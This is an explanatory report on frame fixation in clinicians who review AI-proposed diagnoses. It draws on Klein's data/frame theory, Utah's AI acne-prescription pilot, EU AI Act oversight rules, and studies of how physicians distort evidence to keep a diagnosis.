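# Frame fixation in human review of AI diagnoses, and how well the data/frame theory predicts it

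## What reviewing an AI's diagnosis involves

In human review of AI diagnoses, a clinician decides whether a diagnosis that an AI system proposes should stand. This reviewer may be a radiologist reading a scan on which software has already marked a suspicious area, or a physician approving a prescription that an app has drafted. Hospitals and regulators treat such review as a safeguard. They expect the AI to be wrong sometimes and the reviewer to notice.

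Frame fixation is one way the safeguard can fail. The term belongs to the data/frame theory of psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues, which describes how people make sense of events by fitting facts into an explanation, or frame. A diagnosis is a frame because it ties a patient's symptoms, history and test results into one account. Fixation means keeping a frame that the available facts no longer support. The theory deals mainly with explanations people form themselves, but the reviewer of an AI's diagnosis often starts from one the AI supplied.

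That difference sets diagnostic AI apart from older medical equipment. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of studies of physicians working with AI, Sánchez (2026) observes that a laboratory analyser supplies measurements for the clinician to interpret, while an AI system supplies interpretations. In the theory's terms, the AI gives the clinician a frame rather than data.

### Three arrangements

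In AI-first review, the clinician sees the system's proposed diagnosis before forming one, then approves, changes or rejects it. This saves the most labour, and it can leave the reviewer with little to do. Doctronic runs an AI prescription-renewal service in Utah. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, its co-founder Matt Pavelle said doctors were still in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work".

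In clinician-first review, the clinician examines the case and commits to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's view, which may prompt a second look. This takes longer, but it records the clinician's unaided judgement, so anyone studying the process can see whether the AI changed it and in which direction. Sánchez includes a similar step in an ideal of "calibrated reliance", in which clinicians think of possible diagnoses before they consult the AI, treat its answer as one piece of evidence and look into any disagreement. At the opposite extreme, the AI's output determines the clinician's judgement, and the clinician resolves disagreements by deferring to it. Sánchez proposes these extremes as a conceptual scheme, and nobody has yet used it to classify real clinicians.

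The AI can also make suggestions during the consultation or procedure, while the clinician is still forming a view. Colonoscopy is the best-studied case. Software analyzes the live video and flags possible growths as the doctor moves the instrument. In a trial with 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, this raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. The doctor judges many prompts in quick succession, each about one spot on the screen. A physician can also consult a chatbot about a puzzling patient while still forming a view, but the chatbot offers a whole explanation, which is much closer to what the data/frame theory covers.

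### Utah's acne pilot

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, October 2026) reported that the state had let a company, Nolla Health, use AI to write first prescriptions for acne, with the degree of physician review changing over three stages. Users fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles with a phone. Within 10 to 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a prescription. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the app can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and it does not handle severe acne. A prescription for acne presupposes a diagnosis of acne, so a physician who approves the prescription also accepts the diagnosis.

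ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description of three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review every prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician checks a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology also describes review that decreases over time, but on a different schedule, with one physician at the start, then daily reviews, then weekly samples.

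The reviewer's job changes from stage to stage. At the start it is AI-first review in the strict sense, and a physician who doubts the diagnosis can stop the prescription. Later, the patient may have been using the cream for days before anyone reviews the case. By the final stage, a patient whose rash is not acne, and who neither improves nor complains, has a nine in ten chance of never having their case reviewed. In the terms of *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), this is a move from real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they do harm, towards systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many cases. Months earlier, the consumer group Public Citizen had objected to such designs in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), which warned of a path on which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

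To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state, no serious adverse events and 95% agreement between the app and the physicians. The value of the agreement figure depends on whether the physicians catch the app's mistakes.

### Right or wrong, kept or changed

An AI's diagnosis is right or wrong, and the reviewer keeps it or changes it. That gives four outcomes:

| | Reviewer keeps the diagnosis | Reviewer changes the diagnosis |
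|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correction, provided the new diagnosis is right |

Over-reliance is keeping a wrong AI diagnosis, and under-reliance is discarding a correct one. Both terms describe the outcome of a review, not how the reviewer reached it.

An agreement rate adds up the two outcomes in the left-hand column, one of which is an error. Suppose an app is right in 90 of 100 cases. A physician who approves everything agrees with it 100% of the time and catches none of its ten mistakes. A more careful physician who accepts all 90 correct diagnoses and catches six of the ten wrong ones agrees 94% of the time. Under a 95% rule, the app would pass with the first physician and fail with the second. Having two physicians review each case helps if they make different mistakes, but helps less if the app's proposed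 answer misleads them both. The same caution applies to Nolla Health's statement that clinicians also agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations in real cases.

Under-reliance gets less attention, though it may be just as common. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. Physicians with access scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model on its own scored 92%. Much of what the model could have contributed never reached the physicians' answers. The scores alone don't show whether the physicians rejected good suggestions or never got them from the model, and only rejecting them counts as under-reliance as defined here.

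### Four errors that look alike

Writers on AI in medicine often fail to distinguish automation bias, the anchoring effect, premature closure and frame fixation. All four can lead a reviewer to approve the same wrong diagnosis. An invented case helps to distinguish them. The app proposes acne for a 45-year-old with red bumps on both cheeks, but the patient has rosacea, another skin disease that causes bumps. Two facts point to rosacea: the patient's face flushes in warm rooms, and the photographs show none of the blackheads and whiteheads typical of acne.

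Automation bias is following a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. A reviewer shows this bias by approving a prescription because the app is usually right, even though the photographs and questionnaire on the screen contradict its diagnosis. The bias depends on the source of the diagnosis, and the same reviewer might have challenged it had it come from a trainee. Automation bias also includes relying on a machine's failure to flag something, as when a radiologist passes over a visible tumour because the software did not mark it.

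The anchoring effect is the pull of a first answer on later ones. A reviewer who would have put the chance of acne at 30% reads "90%" on the screen and settles on 60%. A colleague's guess or the reviewer's own first impression can exert the same pull, so the effect does not depend on a machine. (The data/frame theory uses the word "anchor" in a different sense, for one of the few facts from which a person first builds a frame.)

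Premature closure means ending the search for a diagnosis too early. The reviewer sees that acne would explain the bumps and stops without reading the answer about flushing or looking for blackheads, either of which could have provided evidence against acne.

In frame fixation, the reviewer sees the facts that count against the diagnosis but explains them away. For example, a reviewer checking a diagnosis of acne notices that there are no blackheads and decides that the phone's camera was too coarse to show them. The reviewer then attributes the flushing to a hot summer. Each excuse is plausible enough on its own, and the reviewer keeps the diagnosis of acne.

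These errors can occur together, and a reviewer may move from one to another. Sánchez lists anchoring and premature closure among the typical errors of clinicians working without any AI, so finding them in a reviewer does not show that the AI caused them. A reviewer can also fixate on either the AI's diagnosis or their own. A reviewer who fixates on the AI's wrong frame over-relies on the AI. In clinician-first review, a doctor who fixates on their own wrong diagnosis will explain away the AI's correct one and so under-rely on the AI.

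### What it means to stop revising

A reviewer may keep an AI's diagnosis without checking it, because it looked reasonable at a glance. They may also check it, find a contrary fact and explain that fact away, which is the pattern that the theory of fixation describes. Or they may check it and rightly find no reason to change anything.

That last possibility, called justified retention, covers more cases than one might expect, because the AI's record is itself evidence. The earlier app is right in 90 of 100 cases, so the odds are nine to one in its favour. If the reviewer finds something that turns up three times as often when the app is wrong as when it is right, the odds drop to three to one. The app's diagnosis is still correct three times in four, and a reviewer with no other evidence has good reason to keep it, perhaps while ordering a further test. One time in four, the reviewer will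 keep a wrong diagnosis, which counts as over-reliance in the table above even though the reasoning was sound.

An experimenter cannot distinguish these possibilities from a log of approvals. They also need to know which facts the reviewer looked at, how the reviewer interpreted them, and how reliable the reviewer had reason to think the AI was. More time or a reason to look may help a reviewer who never checks, but is less likely to help one who has already looked and explained the facts away.

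### What the law asks, and what overseers need

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Article mentions by name. Awareness may not be enough. Sánchez reports a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians even though they had received training in AI literacy.

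Article 14 does not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's notice *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems and confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act containing Article 14. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery. Diagnostic software is often sold as a medical device, which suggests that the later date will apply.

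Utah has done this through a contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which relaxes certain state rules for Nolla Health for twelve months. It makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and forbids it from disclaiming liability for harm that the AI's output causes. The agreement expressly withholds the state's endorsement. It cannot waive federal law, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves open whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review.

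Legal authority to override a diagnosis is of little use to a reviewer who cannot tell when to use it. According to Gaube and colleagues, to notice an error, the overseer must have the relevant information, detect the cue that reveals the error and interpret that cue correctly. To act on it, the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and the intervention must be feasible in the time available. In the rosacea case, if the questionnaire never asked about flushing, the reviewer would lack necessary information. A reviewer who blames the camera has the information and detects the cue but misinterprets it. In the data/frame theory, the frame a person already holds guides which facts they pick out, so a wrong diagnosis can impair detection as well as interpretation.

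Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, give a similar list: knowing what the system can and cannot do, seeing what it is doing, having control over it, and intervening in time. They add that a highly reliable system can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent when it nearly always works. Their evidence comes from fieldwork with AI agents in a computational biology laboratory, so it applies to clinics only by analogy. Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework by filling in a template for four fields, including medical diagnosis. This tests whether the categories fit, but not whether reviewers who meet the conditions catch more errors.

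An employer cannot assume that skilled reviewers will stay skilled. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopy in which doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used AI routinely. A single before-and-after study cannot rule out other causes. If using AI caused the drop, however, the doctors were losing the ability they would need to catch its mistakes.

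## How people build, question and replace frames

The data/frame theory came out of research on sensemaking, the deliberate effort to understand events. The US Army paid Klein Associates, Gary Klein's research firm, to do this research from 2001 to 2004. The firm's first model missed important parts of the process, and within a year the researchers had replaced it with an account based on facts and frames. *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007) reports the results of all three years. According to Klein's *Data-Frame Theory*, a short statement on his website, he and two colleagues introduced the theory in 2006. Klein, Jennifer Phillips, Erica Rall and Deborah Peluso published a longer version in a 2007 chapter.

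The researchers took much of their raw material from stories. They re-examined incidents that the firm had collected from firefighters, nurses of premature babies, naval officers and infantry leaders. Some of the firm's staff also contributed 14 accounts of getting lost while driving.

### Facts and frames shape each other

Klein et al. (2007) define a frame as "an explanatory structure that defines entities by describing their relationship to other entities" (quoted in *Klein et al*, Matuschak's reading notes on the chapter). Stories, maps, scripts and plans are all frames, and a diagnosis is mostly a story about how a disease produced the symptoms.

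People fit facts into a frame, and they also fit a frame around the facts. The chapter illustrates this with a Marine Corps exercise, which Commoncog's long essay on the theory, *How Experts Sensemake*, reprints. A young sergeant watching a stretch of desert saw an enemy tank take cover, and reported one tank. A brigadier general saw the same tank. He knew that tanks seldom operate alone, so he looked where a second would probably be, and found it. He continued this way until he had located a whole tank company and its camouflaged logistics post. The other tanks became facts only for the general, because only he had a frame that included them.

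Klein's group therefore rejects the idea that people first collect neutral facts and then interpret them. Facts also affect the frame, either by filling it in or by failing to fit it.

### Anchors, and when sensemaking ends

Sieck and colleagues found that one or two key facts, or anchors, are enough to bring a first frame to mind, and that people use three or four anchors at most.

Another of the chapter's examples shows how anchors work. An Army captain tried to work out why two helicopters had collided on a night exercise. At first he knew only that it had been dark, and he supposed that a pilot wearing night-vision goggles had drifted off course. When he heard that the weather had been bad, he suspected cloud. Then he learned that the helicopters had been flying below the clouds and that the rear one was carrying a load on a sling, which would have made it slow to stop. That explained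 the crash, but not why the least agile helicopter was at the rear when it should have been in front. He was satisfied only when he found out that a change of wind had forced the group onto an unrehearsed route, with a sharp U-turn and the loaded helicopter last.

He stopped there because his story and his facts agreed. In the theory, sensemaking ends when no important fact remains unexplained and no important part of the frame remains unclear. A surprise can start it again.

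A story can agree with the data a person considers relevant and still be false. The captain reached agreement by changing his story until it covered the facts, but he could also have reached it by deciding that the position of the loaded helicopter didn't matter, and he would have felt he had finished either way.

### The six activities in one case

In the data/frame theory, a person who has a frame can do six things with it. The table draws on the plainest account of these, which Phillips and Battaglia wrote for military trainers in *Instructional Methods for Training Sensemaking Skills* (2003).

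| Activity | What starts it | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Elaborating | Gaps in a frame that otherwise fits | A fuller account and more specific expectancies |
| Questioning | A fact that conflicts with the frame or violates an expectancy | Doubt, which may concern the frame or the fact |
| Preserving | A decision that the frame is right after all | The same frame, with the contrary fact discounted |
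| Comparing | A second plausible frame | Evidence that favours one of the two |
| Seeking | Rejection of a frame with no replacement ready | New anchors and a candidate frame |
| Reframing | A rival that explains the facts better | A new frame, in which old facts may change their meaning |

In an invented case, a 58-year-old man with high blood pressure comes to an emergency department sweating and with severe chest pain. His electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, suggests that part of the heart muscle is short of blood. The pain and the tracing are the anchors that bring to the physician's mind a frame she has used hundreds of times, a heart attack, in which a clot blocks an artery that feeds the heart.

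She begins by elaborating the frame. She asks about smoking and family history, gives a blood thinner, and orders a test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. The man smokes, and his father had a heart attack at 60. He also mentions an ache between his shoulder blades, which she puts down to the boxes he moved yesterday. The frame now has more detail, and she has formed expectancies from it, such as that troponin should rise over the next few hours and that blood pressure should be about the same in both arms.

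Questioning a frame involves only noticing that something doesn't fit it. For example, a nurse measures an upper blood pressure reading of 165 in a patient's right arm and 120 in the left, and the physician notices that this doesn't fit the diagnosis. At this point, either the diagnosis or the measurement could be wrong.

She decides that the cuff was loose and keeps heart attack as her explanation. This is called preserving the frame, and it isn't always a mistake, because cuffs do slip. Phillips and Battaglia describe a student pilot who also preserved his frame, but his directional gyroscope was faulty. He wasn't bothered when a runway lay 20 or 30 degrees off the direction on his map, and he still trusted his instruments after a later runway was off by more than 45 degrees. He accepted that he was lost only when he reached the Ohio River 30 to 40 miles east of where he had meant to be.

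The nurse repeats the measurement with another cuff and finds the same difference in blood pressure between the man's arms. The physician now considers a rival diagnosis, a clot in the arteries of the lung, which can also cause chest pain and sweating. She checks the same facts against both diagnoses. The man's oxygen level is normal, which counts against the lung clot, and neither diagnosis explains the difference between his arms.

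She has to seek another frame, so she goes back to the patient for something to build it on. He tells her the pain was worst in the first second, whereas heart attack pain more often builds over minutes. The sudden onset and the difference between the arms, until now a nuisance, become her new anchors. Together they suggest a tear in the inner wall of the aorta, the large artery that carries blood out of the heart. Blood forces its way between the layers of the wall and can squeeze shut arteries that branch off the aorta, including one to an arm.

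A scan shows the tear, and she reframes. The ache between the shoulder blades, which she had dismissed, follows the path of the damage down the aorta. The electrocardiogram was accurate, but she now attributes its result to the tear, which has cut off the blood supply to part of the heart. Her goals also change. The blood thinner that helps in a heart attack could now kill the patient, so she stops it and calls a surgeon.

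People can go through these activities in a different order or skip some, and many episodes end with elaborating. Another physician might have thought of the aorta as soon as she saw the two readings, and gone straight from questioning to comparing. A nurse in the 2007 chapter did something like this with a premature baby who had been doing well. When the baby lay limp in her mother's arms, the nurse began to consider a second frame, infection, alongside the first. Over the next two and a half hours, she saw the baby's skin turn grey, food collect in her stomach and pauses in her breathing become more frequent. The nurse was convinced that the baby had an infection before the laboratory confirmed it.

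### What the theory claims about experts

Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006) deny that the theory is common sense, though the account so far is mostly vocabulary and can sound that way. Their paper, *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*, lists five subjects on which the theory and its research depart from common beliefs, including commitment to hypotheses, confirmation bias and whether sensemaking is a skill. Several claims on these subjects are specific enough to be proved wrong.

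Experts and novices use the same strategies. Both elaborate, question and compare frames, and they draw the same kinds of inference. Experts do better because they know more about their field and can build richer frames. Phillips and Battaglia cite a 1984 experiment by Feltovich and colleagues, who gave physicians cases in which the obvious textbook meaning of a test result was wrong for that patient. The more experienced physicians saw how the patient's history changed the meaning of the result and reached the right diagnosis, while the less experienced ones followed the textbook.

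If the claim is correct, nobody can teach sensemaking as a general skill. Phillips and Battaglia tested this by training ten Marine lieutenants with computer-based ambush exercises and expert mentors. In a pilot study, practice on one kind of trap did not help the trainees anticipate the next, even though the terrain, mission and people were identical. When the researchers instead tested lieutenants on the same kind of trap in new terrain, those who had trained on it had learned how that kind of ambush goes wrong, and they did significantly better than those who hadn't.

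A related claim is that experts have richer expectancies. A cardiologist has more, and more specific, expectations of a heart attack than a medical student does, so more observations can violate them. On this account, experts are about as likely as anyone else to start with a wrong frame, but they find out sooner that it is wrong.

According to Commoncog's account of the 2007 chapter, experts commit to a frame early, watch for violated expectancies and correct themselves quickly, whereas textbooks on bias advise people to keep an open mind and delay their conclusions. The reasoning is that a person without a frame has no expectations for the data to violate. The physician in the chest-pain case noticed the gap between the arms because she suspected a heart attack, which had led her to expect no gap. A colleague with no diagnosis in mind might have recorded both numbers without questioning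 them.

Klein's group makes a similar argument about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In a passage that Commoncog quotes, they suggest that the supposed bias may be a person using a frame to guide a search. They add that looking for contrary evidence is itself hard and may require a competing frame. The nurse looked for signs of infection rather than signs that the baby was unwell in some unspecified way.

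Some support for this comes from anaesthesia. *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* (2009) presents a computer model of diagnosis based on the behaviour of 39 trainees who had treated a simulated patient with a breathing problem. The paper concludes that confirmation bias, usually regarded as harmful, can help. Because the model was fitted to one emergency, this finding does not show that early commitment works better in general.

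Commoncog describes expert doctors as grouping diseases that share a set of symptoms, even if they are otherwise unrelated, and ruling them out one at a time. For chest pain, the list would include a heart attack, a clot in the lung and a torn aorta. Working through the list looks much more like keeping an open mind than committing early. Commoncog says the list works because the human body changes so little, and reserves early commitment for fast-changing fields such as war and business. If that is right, the theory's boldest claim, about early commitment, may not apply to most diagnosis.

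### The Army experiments

Sieck and colleagues tested some of these ideas on specialists in information operations, the branch of the Army that tries to influence what local people and opponents believe. In the first study, six experts and six novices read a series of 11 to 17 situation reports from peacekeeping in Bosnia, one at a time, and explained what they thought was happening. In one series, complaints about sewage in a refugee camp turned out to be early signs of a cholera outbreak. The two groups drew the same types of inference, but the experts made more connections between reports and were more willing to doubt a report's quality, while the novices tended to take reports at face value.

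The researchers later reanalysed the transcripts of 11 participants, five of them experts. They split what each person had said into single statements and sorted these by activity. Of the statements concerned with understanding the situation, elaborating made up 64% for experts and 61% for novices, questioning 32% and 37%, and comparing 5% and 2%. None of these differences was statistically significant, which fits the claim that experts and novices use the same strategies, but with only 11 people the analysis could easily have missed a real difference. The coders also had a category for remarks that pointed out an anomaly but never used it, so the study provides little evidence about how people treat contrary facts.

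The largest experiment involved 60 people: 20 laypeople from around Dayton, Ohio, 23 trainees who had nearly finished their course but had no field experience, and 17 specialists who had worked in the field. Four of the specialists counted as experts because their colleagues had nominated them, though several participants objected that the field was too new to have any. Everyone read two short scenarios, rated how well they understood each and thought aloud about it. Both scenarios came from real incidents that American personnel had at first misread, and the researchers left out how the incidents ended.

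One scenario concerned the governor of an Afghan province. He supported the new government and had no known ties to its enemies over the previous ten years, yet he had met American adversaries more than once and had left town for two or three weeks. In the real incident, he was trying to improve relations between the factions in his province, but most Americans thought he was hostile. Of the 17 participants with field experience, 12% considered that he might be acting pragmatically, compared with 5% of laypeople and none of the trainees, though these differences were too small to be significant.

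The experienced group did treat the evidence more critically. Of those with field experience, 77% questioned the facts that made the governor look hostile, compared with 65% of trainees and 45% of laypeople. They also considered more hypotheses than the trainees, an average of 1.41 against 0.78. Laypeople averaged 1.15, which did not differ reliably from either group. Afghan culture was brought up by 53% of the experienced group but only 5% of laypeople.

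The other scenario was set in Kosovo, where American troops escorted a bus that took Serb students to college. When the Army withdrew the armoured escorts in stages, ridership fell from 60–80 a day to 10. The students' mothers were keeping them at home, but the Americans had aimed their publicity campaign at the students, assuming that college students decide for themselves whether to go to class. The researchers counted how many participants asked either of two questions that could have revealed the mothers' role.

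| Question asked | Laypeople (20) | Trainees (23) | Field experience (13) | Nominated experts (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why have the students stopped riding? | 10% | 4% | 23% | 50% |
| Is someone else making the decision? | 5% | 9% | 23% | 50% |

The 50% in the last column represents two people. If the experts are grouped with the others who have field experience, five of those 17 people asked each question, compared with three of the 43 without such experience. That difference is statistically significant and is the project's clearest sign that experience helps people question a frame. Still, only a minority of those with experience asked, and asking did not lead them to the answer. Only three of the 60 people suggested that the students' families were deciding, and those with field experience were no more likely to do so than the rest.

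The bus result also casts some doubt on the claim that experts and novices use the same strategies. Sieck and colleagues found no difference in how much of their thinking the two groups gave to questioning, but a considerable difference in what they asked. Whether asking a better question is a different strategy or the same strategy used with more knowledge depends on how finely one divides strategies, which the theory doesn't specify.

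### Do experts fixate less?

Before the last round of experiments, the researchers reasoned that if avoiding early conclusions is good practice, experts should do it. Experts should be less confident in ambiguous situations, follow more threads of a story and consider more explanations. Sieck and colleagues called the evidence on whether experts are less prone to fixation "quite mixed".

They cited the additional hypotheses, the closer questioning of awkward evidence and the greater readiness to suspend judgement as evidence in favour. The evidence against was that confidence tended to rise with experience. In the governor scenario, people with field experience initially rated their understanding at 71 out of 100, trainees at 69 and laypeople at 53. In the Bosnia study, the experts used fewer qualifying words such as "maybe" than the novices did, and spread their attention over no more story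 lines.

The figures on suspended judgement fit poorly with the claim that experts commit early while laypeople keep an open mind. In the governor scenario, 59% of those with field experience said that one should wait for more evidence before judging him, compared with only 30% of laypeople.

This is not clearly a refutation. The trainees, who had never worked in the field, suspended judgement almost as often (57%), so the habit may come from the Army's course rather than from experience. The two coders initially agreed on whether a participant had suspended judgement in only 56% of cases, the lowest agreement for any category in that scenario. People can also have a favourite explanation and still say they want more evidence, which would explain how the same group could be both more confident and more cautious. Sieck and colleagues promised to reconcile the conflicting results, but the discussion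 that follows describes the six activities without doing so.

The governor and bus scenarios were also limited as a test of fixation. Participants received all the facts at once, on paper. They never formed a view and then saw a fact that contradicted it, so they had no chance to cling to a frame or give it up.

### Criticisms of the theory

Attfield, Fields and Baber are broadly sympathetic to the theory, but in *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking* they object that its central term, "frame", covers both general knowledge and beliefs about a particular situation. In the chest-pain case, the physician's knowledge of how heart attacks behave is a frame, and so is her belief that this man is having one. The belief was wrong, but her general knowledge was sound and allowed her to notice that the arm readings didn't fit. Fixation makes sense only as a fault in the particular belief,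 and this report calls a diagnosis a frame in that sense.

Attfield and colleagues also doubt that people work with one frame at a time. A physician reading the electrocardiogram draws on her knowledge of tracings, hearts and this patient all at once. Baber (2015), in *Collaborative sense making*, used the theory to describe groups of intelligence analysts and also saw them explore the data along parallel, overlapping lines. Two further criticisms are that the theory barely covers people's values and that it can easily be read as describing only one person's thinking. But in a hospital, one person may take the blood pressure, another may read the scan, and both may receive the diagnosis through a form.

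Researchers also define "data" differently. Phillips and Battaglia define data as pieces of information in the environment, such as the colour of a baby's skin. Sieck and colleagues hold that people use their frames to construct data. If that is right, a person with the wrong frame may not have the contrary facts at all, and an observer who accuses them of ignoring the evidence is using a different frame. An experimenter, unlike an interviewer, can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand which facts count against a diagnosis and recording whether the participant saw them.

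Most of the evidence comes from interviews. People who describe how they realised they were lost already know the outcome, and may remember doubts they did not have at the time. The researchers also kept revising the model until it covered the incidents they had collected, so its fit to those incidents does not test it. Sieck and colleagues judged the six activities "necessary and sufficient" to cover the sensemaking they had witnessed, but added that they still needed to describe more precisely how each one works.

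Few of the studies were designed to disprove the theory. Commoncog says the theory has gone two decades without being falsified, and that finding one expert who does well at real work by keeping an open mind would refute the claim about early commitment. But it then advises anyone who thinks they have found such an expert to check whether someone else performs even better. A defender of the theory could use that advice to dismiss almost any counterexample.

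A more serious problem is that the six activities cover almost any response to a contrary fact. A person can doubt the frame, defend it, compare it with another or give it up, and the theory has a name for each. It would have fit equally well if the physician had blamed the second cuff too. The theory does not specify how many contrary facts it takes, or how strong they must be, before a person stops defending a frame and starts looking for a new one.

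## How a wrong frame survives contrary facts

The physician who blamed a loose cuff for the odd blood-pressure reading was preserving her frame. Sieck and colleagues list four forms of frame preservation: knowledge shields, explaining data away, distortions and fixation errors.

People use a knowledge shield to play down a contrary fact, and they explain data away by giving a reason why the fact doesn't fit. The two are hard to separate. In the project's first year, the same researchers defined knowledge shields as arguments for explaining away new data that didn't fit, a definition that covers both. With either one, the person has noticed the fact and can usually tell a colleague why it doesn't matter.

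Distortion is harder to spot. While extending the frame, the person comes across a fact that could have exposed its flaw, but discards the fact or interprets it as harmless. The result is a fixation error, in which the person stops considering other frames or keeps one they should abandon. One mistake then tends to lead to another. For example, a driver who misreads the map and takes the wrong church for the landmark then has to misidentify the next bridge as well.

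### Where these ideas came from

Most of this part of the theory comes from earlier research on experts' mistakes. *Cognitive Rigidity*, a page on the medical education site LITFL, credits Feltovich and colleagues (2001) with describing more than 20 "knowledge shields" that paediatric cardiologists had used to dismiss contrary evidence and hold on to a wrong first diagnosis.

*LCS*, a chapter based on Feltovich's doctoral thesis, is named for the "logical competitor set", a group of diseases that a doctor should consider together because they look alike. Sieck and colleagues say that considering these diseases together is how experts escape a wrong diagnosis that traps novices.

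Johnson's group also described a kind of case that can mislead people in this way, the garden-path problem. Early cues point strongly to a plausible but wrong answer, and later cues, which are usually weaker, point to the right one. The chest-pain case is an example, since the pain and the heart tracing came before the arm readings, which were a weaker clue.

Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) stress in *Behind Human Error*, a review of research on accidents, that a person who makes a garden-path error may know everything needed to reach the right answer. The error occurs when the person applies a way of reasoning that works for most cases to one it suits badly. The researchers therefore attribute the error to the combination of the case and the method rather than to a bias in the person.

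The same review summarises an influential account of fixation by De Keyser and Woods (1990). On this account, the first assessment is usually reasonable given what the person knew at the time, but the person does not revise it when the situation changes or new evidence arrives. An observer can call this fixation only if the behaviour persists over time and the person had opportunities to revise, meaning cues that could have prompted a rethink had the person noticed and understood them.

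De Keyser and Woods saw three patterns:

- "This and nothing else": people stick to one strategy or goal, repeat the same action and recheck the same readings. They often notice that nothing is working but carry on.
- "Everything is O.K.": people fail to react to several signs of trouble, because they discount each one or find a harmless reason for it.
- "Everything but that": people have many hypotheses and jump from one action to another, but never think of the correct explanation.

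The last of these does not fit the definition of frame fixation, since someone who keeps changing their mind isn't holding on to a frame. Later researchers studying anaesthetists treated it as a separate failure. *No simple fix for fixation errors* (2010), an article on anaesthesia, uses "fixation" even more loosely, to mean concentrating on one aspect of a case at the expense of more relevant ones. This is a fault of attention and need not involve a diagnosis.

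Woods and colleagues suggest several causes of fixation. People may fail to shift their attention as an incident develops, fail to recall something they know, or struggle to think of another hypothesis that would explain the anomalies. They may also prefer a single explanation when two things have gone wrong at once. Evidence from successful and unsuccessful revisions shows that breaking a fixation usually takes someone with a fresh view of the situation.

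### Why people should sometimes explain facts away

Many apparent facts that contradict a frame are false. Laboratories mix up samples, and some hospital alarms go off constantly for no good reason. If an alarm is false nine times out of ten, a doctor who always explains it away is right nine times and dangerously wrong once, and the reasoning looks identical each time. LITFL makes the general point that people would probably understand less if they dropped their mental models at the first anomaly.

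Woods and colleagues describe this as a dilemma without a general solution. Someone who shifts attention to every new signal may never form a coherent picture, but someone who doesn't may miss the signal that matters. The researchers also warn about judging such cases afterwards. An investigator who knows that the aorta was torn will think the arm readings should obviously have caused concern, even though a loose cuff was a reasonable explanation at the time.

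### How far physicians bend new findings

Unlike a knowledge shield, which can be heard when a doctor talks, distortion has to be measured. In *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney (2009) gave 84 family physicians a case of chest pain. Some features pointed to the heart, others to a pulled muscle, and one was ambiguous. Physicians who settled on a pulled muscle played down important cues to fit that diagnosis, while those who settled on a heart problem took the same cues as evidence for it. Most physicians were fairly or very certain of their answer.

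That result doesn't establish the direction of cause, because the physicians chose their own diagnoses. Some may have settled on a pulled muscle because they already gave little weight to the cardiac cues. A later experiment removed this problem by controlling which diagnosis physicians started with.

Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments*, asked 102 family physicians to read three cases, each with two competing diagnoses. One patient, for example, was tired because of either diabetes or depression. The researchers varied which diagnosis the opening information, or "steer", favoured. The physicians then read several findings that favoured neither diagnosis. After each finding, they rated on a 21-point scale which diagnosis it supported, and then estimated how likely each diagnosis now was.

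Another 36 physicians rated the same findings in random order, separated from the cases, so they had no leading diagnosis. Distortion was the difference between the two groups' ratings, counted as positive when it favoured the diagnosis the physician already leaned towards.

Physicians interpreted the neutral findings as support for their leading diagnosis. The more strongly they believed in that diagnosis, the more they distorted the next finding, by about 0.3 points for each extra point of belief. The distortion was modest, averaging 1.04 points among physicians with more than ten years in practice and 1.78 among those with less experience.

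In the last case, physicians then saw three findings that contradicted the steer, which left the evidence for the two diagnoses equally strong. Even so, 56% of those who had at first favored the diagnosis the steer suggested remained committed to it. Kostopoulou and colleagues also found that physicians who distorted the evidence more were more likely to stay committed (odds ratio 1.4, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.79).

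So a physician can hold on to a diagnosis without arguing for it, by reading each new finding as slightly more favourable than it is. But 44% did not stay committed, even though nobody prompted them to reconsider. The physicians could not order tests or ask questions, so the experiment does not measure how a leading diagnosis affects what a doctor looks for. It also does not show that distortion leads to wrong diagnoses in practice, which nobody had investigated when Nurek, Kostopoulou and Vadillo published *The Role of Predecisional Information Distortion in Misdiagnosis* in 2016.

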